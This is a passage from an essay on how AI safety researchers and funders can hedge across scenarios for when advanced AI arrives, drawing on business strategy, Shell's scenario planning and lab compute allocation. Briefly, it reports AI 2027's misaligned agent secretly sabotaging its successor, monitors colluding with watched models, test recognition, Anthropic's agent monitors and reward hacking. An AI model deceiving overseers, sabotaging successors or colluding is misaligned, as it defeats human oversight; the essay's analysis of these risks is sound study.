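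When researchers pool many studies, the benefits look much smaller. Kerry (2019), in *Learning organizational ambidexterity*, reports that one such analysis, *Organizational Ambidexterity and Performance* (2013), found a correlation of only 0.06 between ambidexterity and performance. If both follow a normal distribution, a company with above-average ambidexterity has about a 52% chance of above-average performance. The 2013 analysis found stronger effects in studies that relied on people's impressions of performance or measured everything at a single point in time. These are the studies most open to bias, since people who like their company may rate everything about it highly.

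The average is hard to interpret because researchers define ambidexterity loosely. Some add or multiply a company's scores for exploration and exploitation, while others measure how evenly it balances the two. A company that does very little of either can therefore count as ambidextrous in one study and not in another. *Ambidexterity and innovation*, which draws on 330 studies, questions whether ambidexterity improves performance directly and suggests that any benefit comes through innovation.

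*Structural and contextual approaches to ambidexterity* (2019) is more useful for choosing a design. It pooled the results of earlier studies and found that separate units help companies of all sizes balance exploration and exploitation, especially in high technology. Service companies did better without them. Technical safety research looks more like high technology, but advising governments may be closer to a service. The evidence on taking turns is harder to use because researchers have handled time in too many different ways, according to *Managing the tensions between exploration and exploitation*, a review of 52 studies.

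Pursuing two strategies at once isn't always better. O'Reilly and Tushman (2008) cite a study of 300 small companies in which those that pursued both efficiency and flexibility did worse than those that chose one. A safety organisation with ten employees might do better to commit to one scenario and leave hedging to the rest of the field.

### What senior managers have to do

Keeping a separate unit going is harder than setting it up. O'Reilly and Tushman think senior managers first have to give everyone a convincing reason for doing both kinds of work. At Ciba Vision, a maker of contact lenses, the president, Glenn Bradley, adopted the slogan "Healthy Eyes for Life", which covered both the old lenses and the products that might replace them. He also paid managers mainly for the whole company's results. Managers who earn a bonus only when conventional lenses sell have a reason to obstruct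 anything that would compete with those lenses.

New units also need money that the existing business can't take back. In 1991, Bradley cancelled dozens of small research projects on conventional lenses at Ciba Vision and gave the entire corporate research budget to six attempts at a breakthrough, leaving the old business to pay for its own small improvements. The new units had their own research, finance and marketing staff. Annual sales, which had been stuck at about $300 million, were over $1 billion ten years later. Nobody can say how much of that growth would have happened with a different structure.

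Someone also needs the authority to move people and money when circumstances change. IBM funded small ventures that often lost money, closed those that missed their milestones and moved successful ones into its main business. If nobody has the power to close a failing venture, a protected budget can keep it going for years. Bradley also needed authority over the established business, and he asked some executives to leave after they fought his decision.

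O'Reilly and Tushman recommend keeping new work inside an organisation, in a separate unit, only when it is strategically important and can use what the organisation already has. Ciba Vision developed a successful drug for an eye disease but handed it to its parent company, because the drug needed different technology, factories and sales channels. By the same reasoning, teams preparing for early and late arrival belong in one laboratory if both need access to its AI models or the same specialists. A group designing a treaty would probably gain little from sharing an employer with a monitoring team.

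### A field without a chief executive

Nobody runs AI safety as Curley ran *USA Today*, so the field needs other ways to set shared aims, protect budgets and move resources. Nearly everyone in it already wants to prevent a catastrophe, and they would all benefit from survival, as employees do from a company-wide bonus. But that aim is very general, and someone who expects transformative AI in 2029 may see a ten-year project much as the newspaper's executives saw the website, as a drain on money that she could use better.

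Budgets can be protected without a common manager. A funder can promise five years of support and say in advance what would end it early. An independent organisation with its own donors is even safer, because the people it disagrees with can't cut its funding. A field of many organisations therefore gets this separation with little effort, while a company has to create it deliberately.

Moving people is much harder. Suppose the field in the 100-researcher example has 80 people on the short scenario and 20 on the long one, when the best split is 40/60. A manager could reassign 40 people within months. If the field instead has to wait for people to leave, and a tenth of the remaining short-scenario specialists leave each year, it will take between six and seven years to reach 40, even if everyone who leaves moves to the long scenario. Funders can speed this up by offering money for neglected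 work, but they can't make anyone apply.

On the other hand, a manager who can reassign everyone can assign them all to the wrong projects. Had Bradley's six projects all failed, Ciba Vision would have had little other research to fall back on. A field whose funders disagree corrects its mistakes slowly, but no one person can commit the whole field to a bad idea.

March gives a related reason to tolerate poor coordination. Independent projects tend to do worse on average than one coordinated effort, but their results vary more, so one of them may be outstanding. That helps if the field needs a single excellent safety method that every developer can copy. If the main danger comes from the most careless developer, common standards would probably help more.

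### Kinds of work and states of the world

An organisation chooses whether to explore or exploit, but arrival may be early or late whatever it does. A researcher can explore or exploit in preparation for either an early or a late arrival.

| | For early arrival | For late arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting | Improve today's monitoring methods | Train more researchers through an established programme |
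| Exploring | Look for new safety methods that engineers could apply within months | Develop a theory of what makes an AI system trustworthy |

A laboratory that did everything in the early-arrival column would be ambidextrous, but it would have no hedge against late arrival.

In a company, exploration and exploitation can both succeed, and one can fund the other. Ciba Vision used money from its conventional lenses to develop disposable ones. Transformative AI will arrive only once, so at least some of the work preparing for other arrival dates will lose much of its value. Preparing for arrival in 2029 also brings in no income for the people preparing for 2040. Even a strong link between ambidexterity and company profits would therefore be poor evidence for hedging across scenarios.

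The research on companies is more relevant to managing people who work at different speeds. A team preparing for 2029 needs decisions within days and results within months, while a team preparing for 2040 may produce no results for three years. If the laboratory reviews both every six months by the same standard, it will probably close the slower team. O'Reilly and Tushman's results support giving each team its own budget and milestones, under a director who wants both to succeed.

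## What scenario planning says about single bets

A director who runs one team for 2029 and another for 2040 still has to decide which futures to assign teams to. Scenario planning is a common method for deciding this. Planners describe several possible futures, check how each plan would do in each of them, and warn managers not to pick a favourite. A researcher who works for years as if one scenario were true seems to be ignoring that warning.

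### How Shell prepared for an oil crisis

*Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) describes how the oil company Royal Dutch Shell took up scenario planning. Pierre Wack, who led this work through the 1970s, objected that forecasts were often right, so managers came to rely on them, and then they failed just when the world changed and the company most needed them.

His first attempts didn't help much. At Shell's French subsidiary, planners built four scenarios around whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would open up its oil market. These gave managers four obvious strategies that conflicted with one another. Four worldwide scenarios in 1971 were no more useful. A list of every combination of arrival date and alignment difficulty would probably help an AI laboratory just as little.

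The scenarios became more useful when the planners separated what was predetermined from what was uncertain. Wack's example of a predetermined event is the flood that follows heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, which people downstream can confidently expect within days. For oil, his team studied the exporting countries one at a time. Saudi Arabia had huge reserves but couldn't usefully spend much more income, while Indonesia needed the money but lacked the reserves. No exporter had both plenty of oil and plenty of uses for the money, so none had a good reason to pump as much as consumers would soon want. A shortage was therefore predetermined, though its date was uncertain.

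In September 1972, the team showed Shell's top managers six scenarios. Three had a supply crisis around 1975, with different responses from governments. The other three showed what would have to happen for oil to stay plentiful. One of these needed three "miracles", the first of which was finding enough new oil in every region at once. Shell's exploration staff gave each region a 30% chance. If there were only three regions, with independent chances, all three would succeed less than 3% of the time. Managers who expected business as usual could now see how much they were assuming.

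Shell then asked its main refining and marketing companies to test their strategies against two of the crisis scenarios and one in which the world muddled through.

By 1973, Wack's team had dropped the hopeful scenarios and treated an oil crisis as certain. It kept two "phantom" scenarios, in which the crisis came 5 or 15 years late, to estimate how much Shell would regret preparing too soon. It also simulated an oil shock before, during and after a recession. The team had therefore committed to the prediction that a crisis would come, while hedging on when it would come and how governments would respond.

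They could do this because they had strong evidence about reserves, budgets and demand. Much less about AI is predetermined. The time it takes to train a researcher is nearly predetermined, but the difficulty of alignment is far from it.

### How much the scenarios helped

In its history of the method, Shell (2013) claims that its decision makers were mentally prepared for the oil embargo that began in October 1973 because they had already imagined the worst. A popular account, Futures Garden's *Scenario Planning*, repeats the story that Shell rose from seventh to second among the major oil companies, but adds that scholars dispute whether scenarios caused the rise.

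By Wack's own, more modest account, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios before the embargo. The embargo convinced many of the others.

Michael Jefferson became Shell's chief economist in January 1974. Jefferson (2022), in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, calls the scenarios a huge advantage. But he reports that the highest oil price in the January 1973 scenarios was $6.15 a barrel. Before joining Shell, he had told its chairman that his best guess was $10 to $12, and he says the actual rise was in line with what he expected. Wack places "the Rapids", an image of turbulent water, in the 1973 scenarios, but Jefferson traces it to a document from October 1974.

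The scenarios led to at least one expensive mistake. A 1971 scenario in which coal and nuclear power took a larger share of the market encouraged Shell to buy half of a nuclear reactor company in 1973. Shell sold its share in 1981, after concluding that nobody could build the reactor profitably. But Jefferson recalls using scenario work in 1975 to persuade Shell's chemicals planners, who were considering a major expansion, that their customers were only restocking.

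*Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on Shell's archives, finds considerable hyperbole in management writers' accounts of the company's scenarios. It argues that Shell also used the scenarios to influence governments and the public when oil companies' position was under threat. Many of the favourable accounts come from insiders. For example, *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (Cornelius, Romani and Van de Putte, 2005) repeats Wack's point about when forecasts fail, and two of its three authors worked for Shell.

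Harvard Business Review (2013) defends the method by arguing that it was never really about prediction. If so, the $6.15 isn't a fair test. A fair test would compare Shell's decisions with those it would have made without scenarios, which nobody can do for one company in one crisis. Wack's team had a very good analysis of why oil would become scarce, and it probably helped some managers react sooner, but the evidence doesn't support crediting it with Shell's rise.

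### Bets, options and moves that always pay

Courtney, Kirkland and Viguerie (1997) argue in *Strategy Under Uncertainty* that building a strategy on the most likely future, as managers often do, is marginally helpful at best and dangerous at worst when the future is very uncertain. They suggest developing no more than four or five scenarios and sorting possible actions into three kinds. A big bet pays well in some scenarios and loses money in others. An option costs little at first, and the company can expand it or drop it later. A no-regrets move pays off in every scenario.

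For the new researcher in the opening section, the doctorate is a big bet. A funder that pays for a three-month trial of a new research direction is buying an option. But Courtney and colleagues warn that it is often hard to tell whether a small investment reserves "the right to play" or "the right to lose". If a problem takes ten people to make any progress, paying for only one of them has little value as an option.

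Hedging can also make a bet less likely to succeed. When Frederick Smith founded FedEx, he could have limited his risk by leasing standard cargo planes and paying other firms to make local deliveries. But the larger planes would have brought restrictive regulations, and outside firms would have weakened the door-to-door service that made FedEx different. Smith instead committed almost completely, came close to bankruptcy within two years, and then changed the whole industry. His story shows that halving a bold plan may reduce its value by much more than half. It is poor evidence that big bets usually work, because founders who did the same and failed are rarely written about.

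No-regrets moves are hard to find in AI safety because a remedy for one danger can make another worse. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay on how the arrival of advanced AI could go badly, gives the example of restricting access to the best models, which may stop terrorists from using them but also gives more power to those who still have access. The essay does identify some work that would help in most of its scenarios, such as technical safety research, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and making sure the bodies that oversee governments have good AI of their own.

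### Three rules and three answers

Suppose a funder can pay for one of three programmes. The numbers in this table are illustrative. Higher is better, and the percentages are the funder's probabilities.

| Programme | Early arrival at a private company (50%) | Late arrival (30%) | Early arrival in a secret national project (20%) | Expected value | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
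| Emergency plans for today's leading companies | 10 | 1 | 2 | **5.7** | 1 | 8 |
| Training new researchers | 4 | 9 | 1 | 4.9 | 1 | **6** |
| A team of AI evaluators in government | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | **3** | 7 |

A funder that maximizes expected value multiplies each score by the scenario's probability, adds the results and chooses the emergency plans. A funder that cares only about the worst case chooses the evaluators, who never score below 3.

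Regret is the gap between what a programme achieves in a scenario and what the best programme would have achieved there. If AI arrives late, the emergency plans score 1 when training would have scored 9, so the regret is 8. A funder that wants to minimise its largest possible regret chooses training.

Each rule has a weakness. Expected value depends on probabilities that people disagree about. If the funder lowers the chance of early arrival at a private company from 50% to 40%, and keeps the ratio between the other two probabilities the same, training then has a higher expected value than the emergency plans. The worst-case rule doesn't use probabilities, so a funder following it would still choose the evaluators even if they were 99% sure of early arrival at a private company.

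Adding an option that nobody takes can change which programme is best under the regret rule. Suppose there is a fourth programme that scores 12 if there is a secret national project and 0 otherwise. The largest regrets become 10 for the emergency plans, 11 for training, 9 for the evaluators and 10 for the new programme. The funder should now switch from training to the evaluators, although the scores for both are the same as before.

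But a funder rarely has to choose just one programme. If it splits its money equally between emergency plans and training, and half the money buys half the benefit, it scores 7, 5 and 1.5 in the three scenarios. Its largest regret falls to 4, lower than for any single programme, while its expected value falls only from 5.7 to 5.3. Each person it pays can still work full time on one programme.

### Finding the futures in which a plan fails

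Three scenarios can easily leave out the one that matters. Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and his colleagues developed at RAND, uses computer simulations to test a plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. Analysts look for what the failures have in common, change the plan to deal with it, and run the simulations again. They aim for a plan that does reasonably well across many futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

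A water agency in Southern California tested its long-term plan this way. The plan did badly mainly in futures that combined a much drier climate, large cuts in imported water and less rain seeping into the agency's aquifers. The agency could watch for that combination and prepare for it without having to agree on how likely each future was.

An AI safety funder could test its emergency plans in a similar way, varying the date, the difficulty of alignment and the number of developers. It might find that the plans fail whenever the leading developer isn't one of today's companies, and respond by writing a version that a government could take over. But the simulations would be much less trustworthy. Hydrologists have long records of rainfall and river flow, whereas nobody has a tested model of how governments and companies behave as AI overtakes people. If the model is bad, running it a thousand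 times might only make the funder overconfident.

Whatever method planners use, they need to know when to change course. A signpost is an observable event, named in advance, that would show which scenario is unfolding. Courtney and colleagues call the things to watch "trigger variables" and describe how Microsoft used them in the 1990s. Microsoft had bet on its own private online network, but it tracked how fast that network and the internet were gaining subscribers. When it became clear that open networks would win, Microsoft rebuilt its service around the internet. It could do this partly because its engineers had general skills.

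A signpost has to appear early enough to be useful. If an organisation needs three years to train staff for a national AI project, an announcement one year before the project starts is too late. The organisation has to watch for an earlier sign, such as governments reserving large amounts of computing power, and accept more false alarms.

### The April 2026 study

Sarma and colleagues apply much of this to AGI. Their study reviews existing work and adds no new experiments. Large language models drafted most of the text, which the researchers then checked and revised. The researchers advise governments to use forecasts to build scenarios instead of planning around one date. They also advise concentrating on scenarios that are plausible, would matter a great deal and lack preparation, as defence planners do with a crisis over Taiwan. A scenario can therefore deserve attention even if it is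 fairly unlikely. Sarma and colleagues also think tools built for a hard scenario often help in easier ones.

One proposal is for governments to name events that would make them reconsider, such as AI completing without help software projects that take several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research.

The second may already be close. In November, the *AI 2027* forecasters inferred a 1.7-fold speed-up. In a crude model where tasks follow one another and AI does its share instantly, that would mean AI does at least 41% of the work. But a research team's tasks overlap and AI takes time to do them, so people could argue for months about whether AI had reached 50%.

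This is one reason Sarma and colleagues are cautious about "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically. They say thresholds are hard to choose in advance, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. They also point out that AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests that were meant to last for years, without any dramatic change in policy. That history could equally support automatic responses, since governments that were free to decide did little. A reasonable compromise is to leave the decision open but agree beforehand who must meet, and how soon, once a signpost appears.

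Different responses can also wait for different evidence. Sarma and colleagues want demonstrated AI capabilities to trigger security measures, even before a company releases the AI. Support for displaced workers can wait until job losses are visible, but governments need years to build the systems that would deliver it. An annual review is too slow if AI might transform the world in the late 2020s.

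Some leaders of AI companies expected human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. Many of the recommended preparations would come too late in that case, so Sarma and colleagues want governments to start immediately and prioritize whatever they can finish quickly.

The same problem affects the illustrative table. Suppose the government evaluators need until 2032 to become useful, and both early scenarios happen before then. Their scores fall from 3, 3 and 3 to 0, 3 and 0, so their worst case is lower than either of the other programmes'. A slow project that looks useful in every scenario may be a bet on late arrival.

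### Whether scenario exercises improve decisions

There is little good evidence that scenario planning helps organisations. The business magazine strategy+business reports that most companies that create scenarios struggle to base real decisions on them, which fits what Wack saw at Shell before the embargo. In a 2013 experiment with management students, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found that scenario planning made people less likely to change their answer when the same problem was described differently. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that organisations with scenarios do better over ten years.

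The evidence that stories can distort people's judgement is stronger. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked two groups of professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that US-Soviet relations would then be broken off. The second group's estimates were about three times as high, although both events together can't be more likely than the break alone. The invasion gave a reason for the break, so the combination seemed more likely.

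Using several scenarios doesn't fully solve this. Philip Tetlock, who studied experts' political forecasts for two decades, had some of them think through many detailed futures for a country. They raised their probabilities for so many of these futures that the total came to well over 100%. The open-minded experts, who usually forecast better, were the most affected, perhaps because they could imagine how almost anything might happen.

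A researcher can reduce the risk by recording a scenario's probability before writing it out in detail. If she later wants to raise that probability, she should be able to name the evidence that changed her mind and the other scenario that has become less likely. A group can check that its probabilities for competing scenarios add up to 100%.

### What *AI 2027* can teach

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is probably the best-known detailed scenario in AI safety. In it, a company builds a series of AI agents, each of which helps create and align the next. Each agent is more capable than the last but may be less trustworthy. Eventually Agent 4, which is badly misaligned, secretly makes sure that Agent 5 is even worse.

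A planner can learn from this scenario without accepting its dates. If a company relies on Agent 4 to align Agent 5, its staff have to find out whether Agent 4 is trustworthy before they hand over the work. A monitoring method that is ready a year after the handover is too late to inform that decision, even if it works perfectly. Because the scenario is laid out in steps, sceptics also have to say which step they doubt.

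*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* describes *AI 2027* as much more realistic than stories in which one AI suddenly leaps ahead, but argues that its outcome has become less likely. Today's models misbehave in ways related to the task they were given, and don't seem to cooperate in secret on goals of their own. As long as that is true, one model can help to monitor another. Evidence of a monitor colluding with the model it watches would therefore be a good signpost for the *AI 2027* scenario, whatever the year. However, the essay says that such evidence will become harder to find as models get better at recognising tests.

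Many readers took the title of AI 2027 as a forecast that AI would transform the world that year. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the group began writing, but by publication it had moved to 2028, and co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. The group kept the 2027 date because it still thought that year was plausible and didn't want to rewrite a nearly finished draft. Sarma and colleagues note that Kokotajlo's median had moved to about 2030 by late 2025, and the group published an explanation of its changing forecasts in January 2026. Its forecasts have since moved earlier again.

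It is consistent for the story's events to happen earlier than its authors' median forecasts, though this understandably puzzled readers. Suppose a project has five stages, and each has an independent 80% chance of finishing on time. The most likely single outcome is that every stage finishes on time, which has a probability of 33%. Any particular combination of delays has a probability of 8% or less. Someone who wants to tell one concrete story might sensibly tell the one without delays, while expecting at least one delay.

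Sarma and colleagues report sceptics' objection that a chain of plausible steps can be implausible as a whole, just as a plan's assumptions can. A researcher preparing for *AI 2027* should know which of its steps her work depends on. Developing ways to detect collusion between AI models depends on only a few of them, while a plan written for a particular company in a particular month depends on nearly all of them.

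### Who has to survive

Wack was advising managers whose company had to keep operating whatever happened to the price of oil. If Shell had built refineries for a boom that never came, it would have been stuck with them, so its managers needed plans for several futures.

Their employees didn't each need the same range. Wack observes that Shell's managers were already comfortable with the uncertainty of drilling for oil, partly because they knew how to spread the risk between places such as Brazil and the North Sea. A drilling crew drills in one place, and if it finds nothing, the company can survive on what other crews find.

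The advice against single bets is therefore compatible with individual commitment. A funder that divides its money between emergency plans and training follows that advice, and so do the people it pays, as long as somebody is responsible for the whole portfolio. If AI arrives late, the emergency planners will have achieved little, but the funder will still have trained researchers.

Organisations can sometimes commit to one scenario too. If FedEx had failed, its investors would have lost money and people would have sent their parcels another way. A small safety group can take a similar risk, but if the field as a whole ignores a scenario, nobody else will cover it, so the field needs to prepare for more than one.

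A researcher does have to pay her rent, but she can prepare for that with savings and skills that other employers want, which takes much less of her time than a second research programme. Checking that her work wouldn't do harm in other scenarios needn't take long either. The emergency planner, for example, can spend a day asking what would happen to her plan under a secret national project, then go back to writing it for the companies.

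## How AI safety laboratories and funders spread their bets

Checking whether an institution hedges requires comparing what it says with where its people, money and computing power go. Anthropic is the easiest laboratory to check because it has published both a plan covering several scenarios and some figures on its resources.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three kinds of scenario for how difficult alignment could be. In optimistic scenarios, existing training methods are largely sufficient, and the main dangers are problems such as misuse and lost jobs. In intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In pessimistic scenarios, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

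The company planned different work for each scenario. New training methods would be most valuable if alignment proved fairly easy. Research testing whether those methods work would matter more the harder the problem was, and in the pessimistic case it would provide the evidence for persuading the world to stop. Some projects would help in more than one scenario. For example, repeated failures of training methods would be a sign that the problem may be insoluble.

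Anthropic's interpretability team tries to work out what a neural network is doing internally, and its project was "a big, risky bet". A model that passes every safety test may be safe, or it may be clever enough to appear safe. Anthropic thought it would be very difficult to tell these cases apart with interpretability, but nearly impossible without it. The interpretability team could therefore commit fully to its bet while the company hedged.

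The plan aimed mainly at intermediate scenarios, where Anthropic expected safety research to make the most difference, as it would on Delaney's logistic curve. But it gave neither the probability of each scenario nor the share of staff or money assigned to it, so outsiders can't check whether the company has kept to the plan.

Anthropic's stated position has changed little. In December, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, cited "our uncertainties about alignment" as a reason to avoid letting AI systems improve themselves without human oversight (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

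Anthropic's recent work touches all three scenarios. It runs an institute that studies AI's effects on the economy and security, which would matter even if alignment were easy. For the intermediate case, it monitors its own AI agents. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's figures, one system checks agents' actions before they happen. It blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions Anthropic analysed for August. Another flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which around 50 reach a human reviewer. For the pessimistic case, chief executive Dario Amodei has called for a coordinated slowdown, and Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that transparency laws alone are no longer enough.

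The amounts are harder to judge. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's 6% estimate for July 13 to 20. Research and development led by AI systems used about 12% of the same compute. Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a leading model, so the 6% understates the effort. The figure also combines all safety work, so it would be the same if everyone were preparing for the intermediate scenario.

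### What the business assumes

The pessimistic scenario is the hardest for a company to hedge against, because the right response would be to stop building better models. Anthropic once promised something like this. Sarah Myers West, quoted in AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, describes the company's original scaling policy as a pledge to stop if its models' capabilities outstripped its ability to keep them safe.

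The third version of Anthropic's policy dropped the commitment to slow or stop unilaterally. Nathan Calvin, a critic who works on AI safety policy, includes this among nine complaints about the company. Mowshowitz (2026) presents them alongside Amodei's reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility and lists safety measures that lost the company money or political goodwill, such as supporting a California safety law when AI regulation was unpopular. He argues more broadly that a responsible company can raise standards across the industry, and do so far more effectively if it is at the frontier.

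Dropping the promise is defensible, since stopping alone might achieve little if rivals carried on. But Amodei's strategy works only if safety methods can roughly keep up with capabilities and competitors follow a good example. If alignment is close to impossible, a company at the frontier adds to the danger, and Anthropic now depends on governments or rivals agreeing to a halt. Anthropic warned in 2023 that signs of a pessimistic scenario could be sudden and hard to spot, which would leave little time to negotiate one.

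Anthropic also assumes a fair amount about alignment in how it develops its models. IT之家 reports that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervised. This is sensible if the model is trustworthy, but a subtly misaligned model would be helping to shape its successors.

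Anthropic's finances depend on a different bet, that demand for AI will keep growing quickly. It buys most of its computing power through multi-year commitments. If progress stalls, it will still owe those payments, and it may cut slow research that doesn't help sell products. A researcher at such a company who is preparing for 2040 could lose her funding if progress is as slow as her plans assume.

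In July 2023, OpenAI made a more specific commitment, pledging 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years. It planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use many copies of it. This was a bet on superintelligence arriving early and on one approach to aligning it. OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for this work less than a year later, and *Fortune* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received the promised share.

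In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an approach that depends less on dates. Developers would set limits on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. As Kaplan describes the idea, each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The same rule would apply whether the limit came within reach in 2027 or 2035. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect the later training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so a model could become more dangerous without crossing a limit.

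It is even harder to see how OpenAI divides its safety work. Published estimates put research and development at about three quarters of its compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025, but they don't separate out safety. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* used a language model to sort the titles of companies' publications into safety and other topics. It used blog posts for OpenAI and Anthropic but a list of papers for Google DeepMind, so its comparisons between companies aren't very reliable. It also can't show which scenario a paper was meant for.

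### How much compute should go to safety?

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides its computing power among capability research (initially 50%), safety research (5%) and serving customers (45%). The model covers the period from AI that automates coding to AI that outdoes top experts, which takes 18 months at full speed. At that speed, the laboratory has a 75% chance of losing control of its AI. Gan took that figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and doesn't treat it as an estimate.

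Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces all later danger:

danger per month = (danger from models in use + danger from making them more capable) × e^(−S)

When safety gets 5% of compute, S grows by about 0.086 a month, enough to halve the danger roughly every eight months. Half of that growth comes from watching the models a laboratory has already deployed, which needs no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute, so nearly tripling the share to 14.8% speeds up learning by only 36%.

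A regulator in the model wants to cut the risk without taking too much service from customers. Each of the changes below reduces the service customers receive during the 18 months by 11.5%, and none slows capability research.

| Safety's share of compute | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 58% |
| 26% at first, then 5% | 52% |
| More than a third at first, falling to 5% in steps | 51% |

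Early safety work does more good because it protects against everything that comes later. It also takes less away from customers, because the laboratory has less computing power and weaker models to offer them at that stage. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the last plan reduces it to about 14%.

The laboratory could also take compute from capability research. Halving that research's compute delays the end of the period by only about four months, because progress falls less than proportionally and total compute keeps growing. Whether the compute should come from research or from customers depends partly on research's current share. In the basic version, it should come from research if that share is above about 64%. Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing implies that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying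 customers. Gan concludes from this that the compute should come from capability research. But the 73% includes free users and internal use, so research's true share could be below 64%.

The length of the period hardly affects who should bear the loss. In the basic version, customers are the better choice if they will get more than 63.5% of compute after the period ends. That threshold is 60.6% if the period lasts 9 months and 60.9% if it lasts 36 months.

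Gan doesn't vary when the period begins, though that date matters more for hedging between early and late arrival. In a rough extension of the model, if a later start allowed two more years of safety research at the 5% rate, and the knowledge carried over fully to stronger models, the danger throughout would be about an eighth as high. The chance of catastrophe at full speed would fall from 75% to 16%. Knowledge from weaker models may carry over much less well, but people who work on slow research are hoping for this kind of gain.

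Gan also asks what a regulator loses by fixing the shares before knowing how well safety research works. In ten of thirteen variants, a single fixed rule comes within 0.15 percentage points of the best constant rule a regulator with that knowledge could have chosen. In the other three, safety research also makes AI more capable, and a regulator who doesn't know this can do up to 5.9 points worse. A laboratory may therefore be able to set a sensible total without settling every disagreement about alignment. But the fixed rule doesn't guarantee safety. In one variant, where the danger continues after the period ends, the chance of catastrophe is still over 99%.

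The model has one regulated laboratory and treats safety research as a single activity. It is useful for deciding how much to spend and when, but it can't help a director choose between a monitoring team and a theory team.

### Dividing money among worldviews

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is probably the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. It practises "worldview diversification", dividing its money among several sets of assumptions instead of giving everything to the one with the highest estimated return. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky illustrates the problem with chickens. Some people think chickens have essentially no moral significance compared with humans, while others give them at least 1–10% as much, and which view a funder takes could decide where nearly all its money goes.

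Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* lists four current worldviews, which prioritise global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risks, scientific and technological progress, and moral concern that includes animals. The organisation thinks the best reason to divide money among them is that there may be no common scale for comparing them. It accepts that dividing money this way will not do the most good by any single standard.

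Diminishing returns are another reason to spread funding. Good Ventures' *Worldview Diversification* suggests that giving ten times as much to one area might achieve only twice as much good. If that held at every scale, splitting a budget equally between two equally promising areas would do 62% more good than giving it all to one. Even if one area were half as promising as the other, the split would do 22% more good than giving everything to the better one.

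Spreading money also makes it easier to change direction. Good Ventures points out that Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, had changed his mind about three important issues. One was the risk from advanced AI, as Karnofsky explains in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016). A funder with staff in several areas can expand its work in one of them when its views change, instead of starting from nothing.

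One argument against spreading the money is that a philanthropist has less reason than an investor to avoid risk, like the lone researcher in the opening section. With perfect information, a funder might find that one worldview offered far better opportunities and give everything to it. Coefficient Giving replies that its uncertainty is partly about values, and that no amount of information would resolve that part.

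*A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023) argues that separate budgets can miss trades that would benefit every cause. Suppose a funder gives $5 million a year each to animal welfare and AI safety. This year, each million spent on animal welfare does three units of good, and each million spent on AI safety does one. Next year, the figures are reversed. With fixed budgets, each area achieves 20 units over the two years. If animal welfare gets all the money this year and AI safety gets it all next year, each achieves 30. The funder can make this trade without deciding how much animal welfare matters relative to AI safety, but somebody has to notice the opportunity, and AI safety has to trust animal welfare to give up its share next year.

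Work on AI safety falls under the catastrophic-risk worldview, so worldview diversification mostly determines how much money goes to AI rather than to causes such as malaria. It doesn't determine how to divide the AI money between preparing for early and late arrival of advanced AI. The reason for diversifying that Coefficient Giving finds most compelling doesn't apply to that choice, because someone preparing for 2029 and someone preparing for 2040 want to prevent the same kind of catastrophe. A funder can therefore compare their work by probability and leverage. The reasons that still apply are diminishing returns and the ability to change direction.

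Within AI safety, the organisation spreads its money across approaches. In early 2025, it invited proposals for technical safety research in 21 areas and expected to spend about $40 million on them. It also thinks that smaller donors, and those who strongly believe in one worldview, may do well to concentrate their giving. A donor who gives $20,000 a year won't run into diminishing returns.

### Covering assumptions that others neglect

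In 2017, Viktoriya Krakovna suggested another way to divide the money, in an article for the Future of Life Institute, which she co-founded. She thought a line of research was worth funding if it helped to cover the range of reasonable assumptions about future AI. Researchers disagreed about how closely future systems would resemble present ones. Those in companies tended to expect a close resemblance and ran experiments, while MIRI expected less resemblance and worked from first principles. Researchers also disagreed about whether people should specify an AI's goals directly or let it learn them from human feedback, and whether it would be one unified agent or many separate parts.

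Krakovna then looked for gaps and found that too few people were studying AI made of separate parts, or less popular ways of training it. Almost all the work on "reward hacking", in which an AI finds a way to score well without doing what people want, was abstract, and the topic needed more experiments. She also mentioned the idea that funders could hold a lottery among the proposals that passed a quality check, so that their own tastes wouldn't decide everything.

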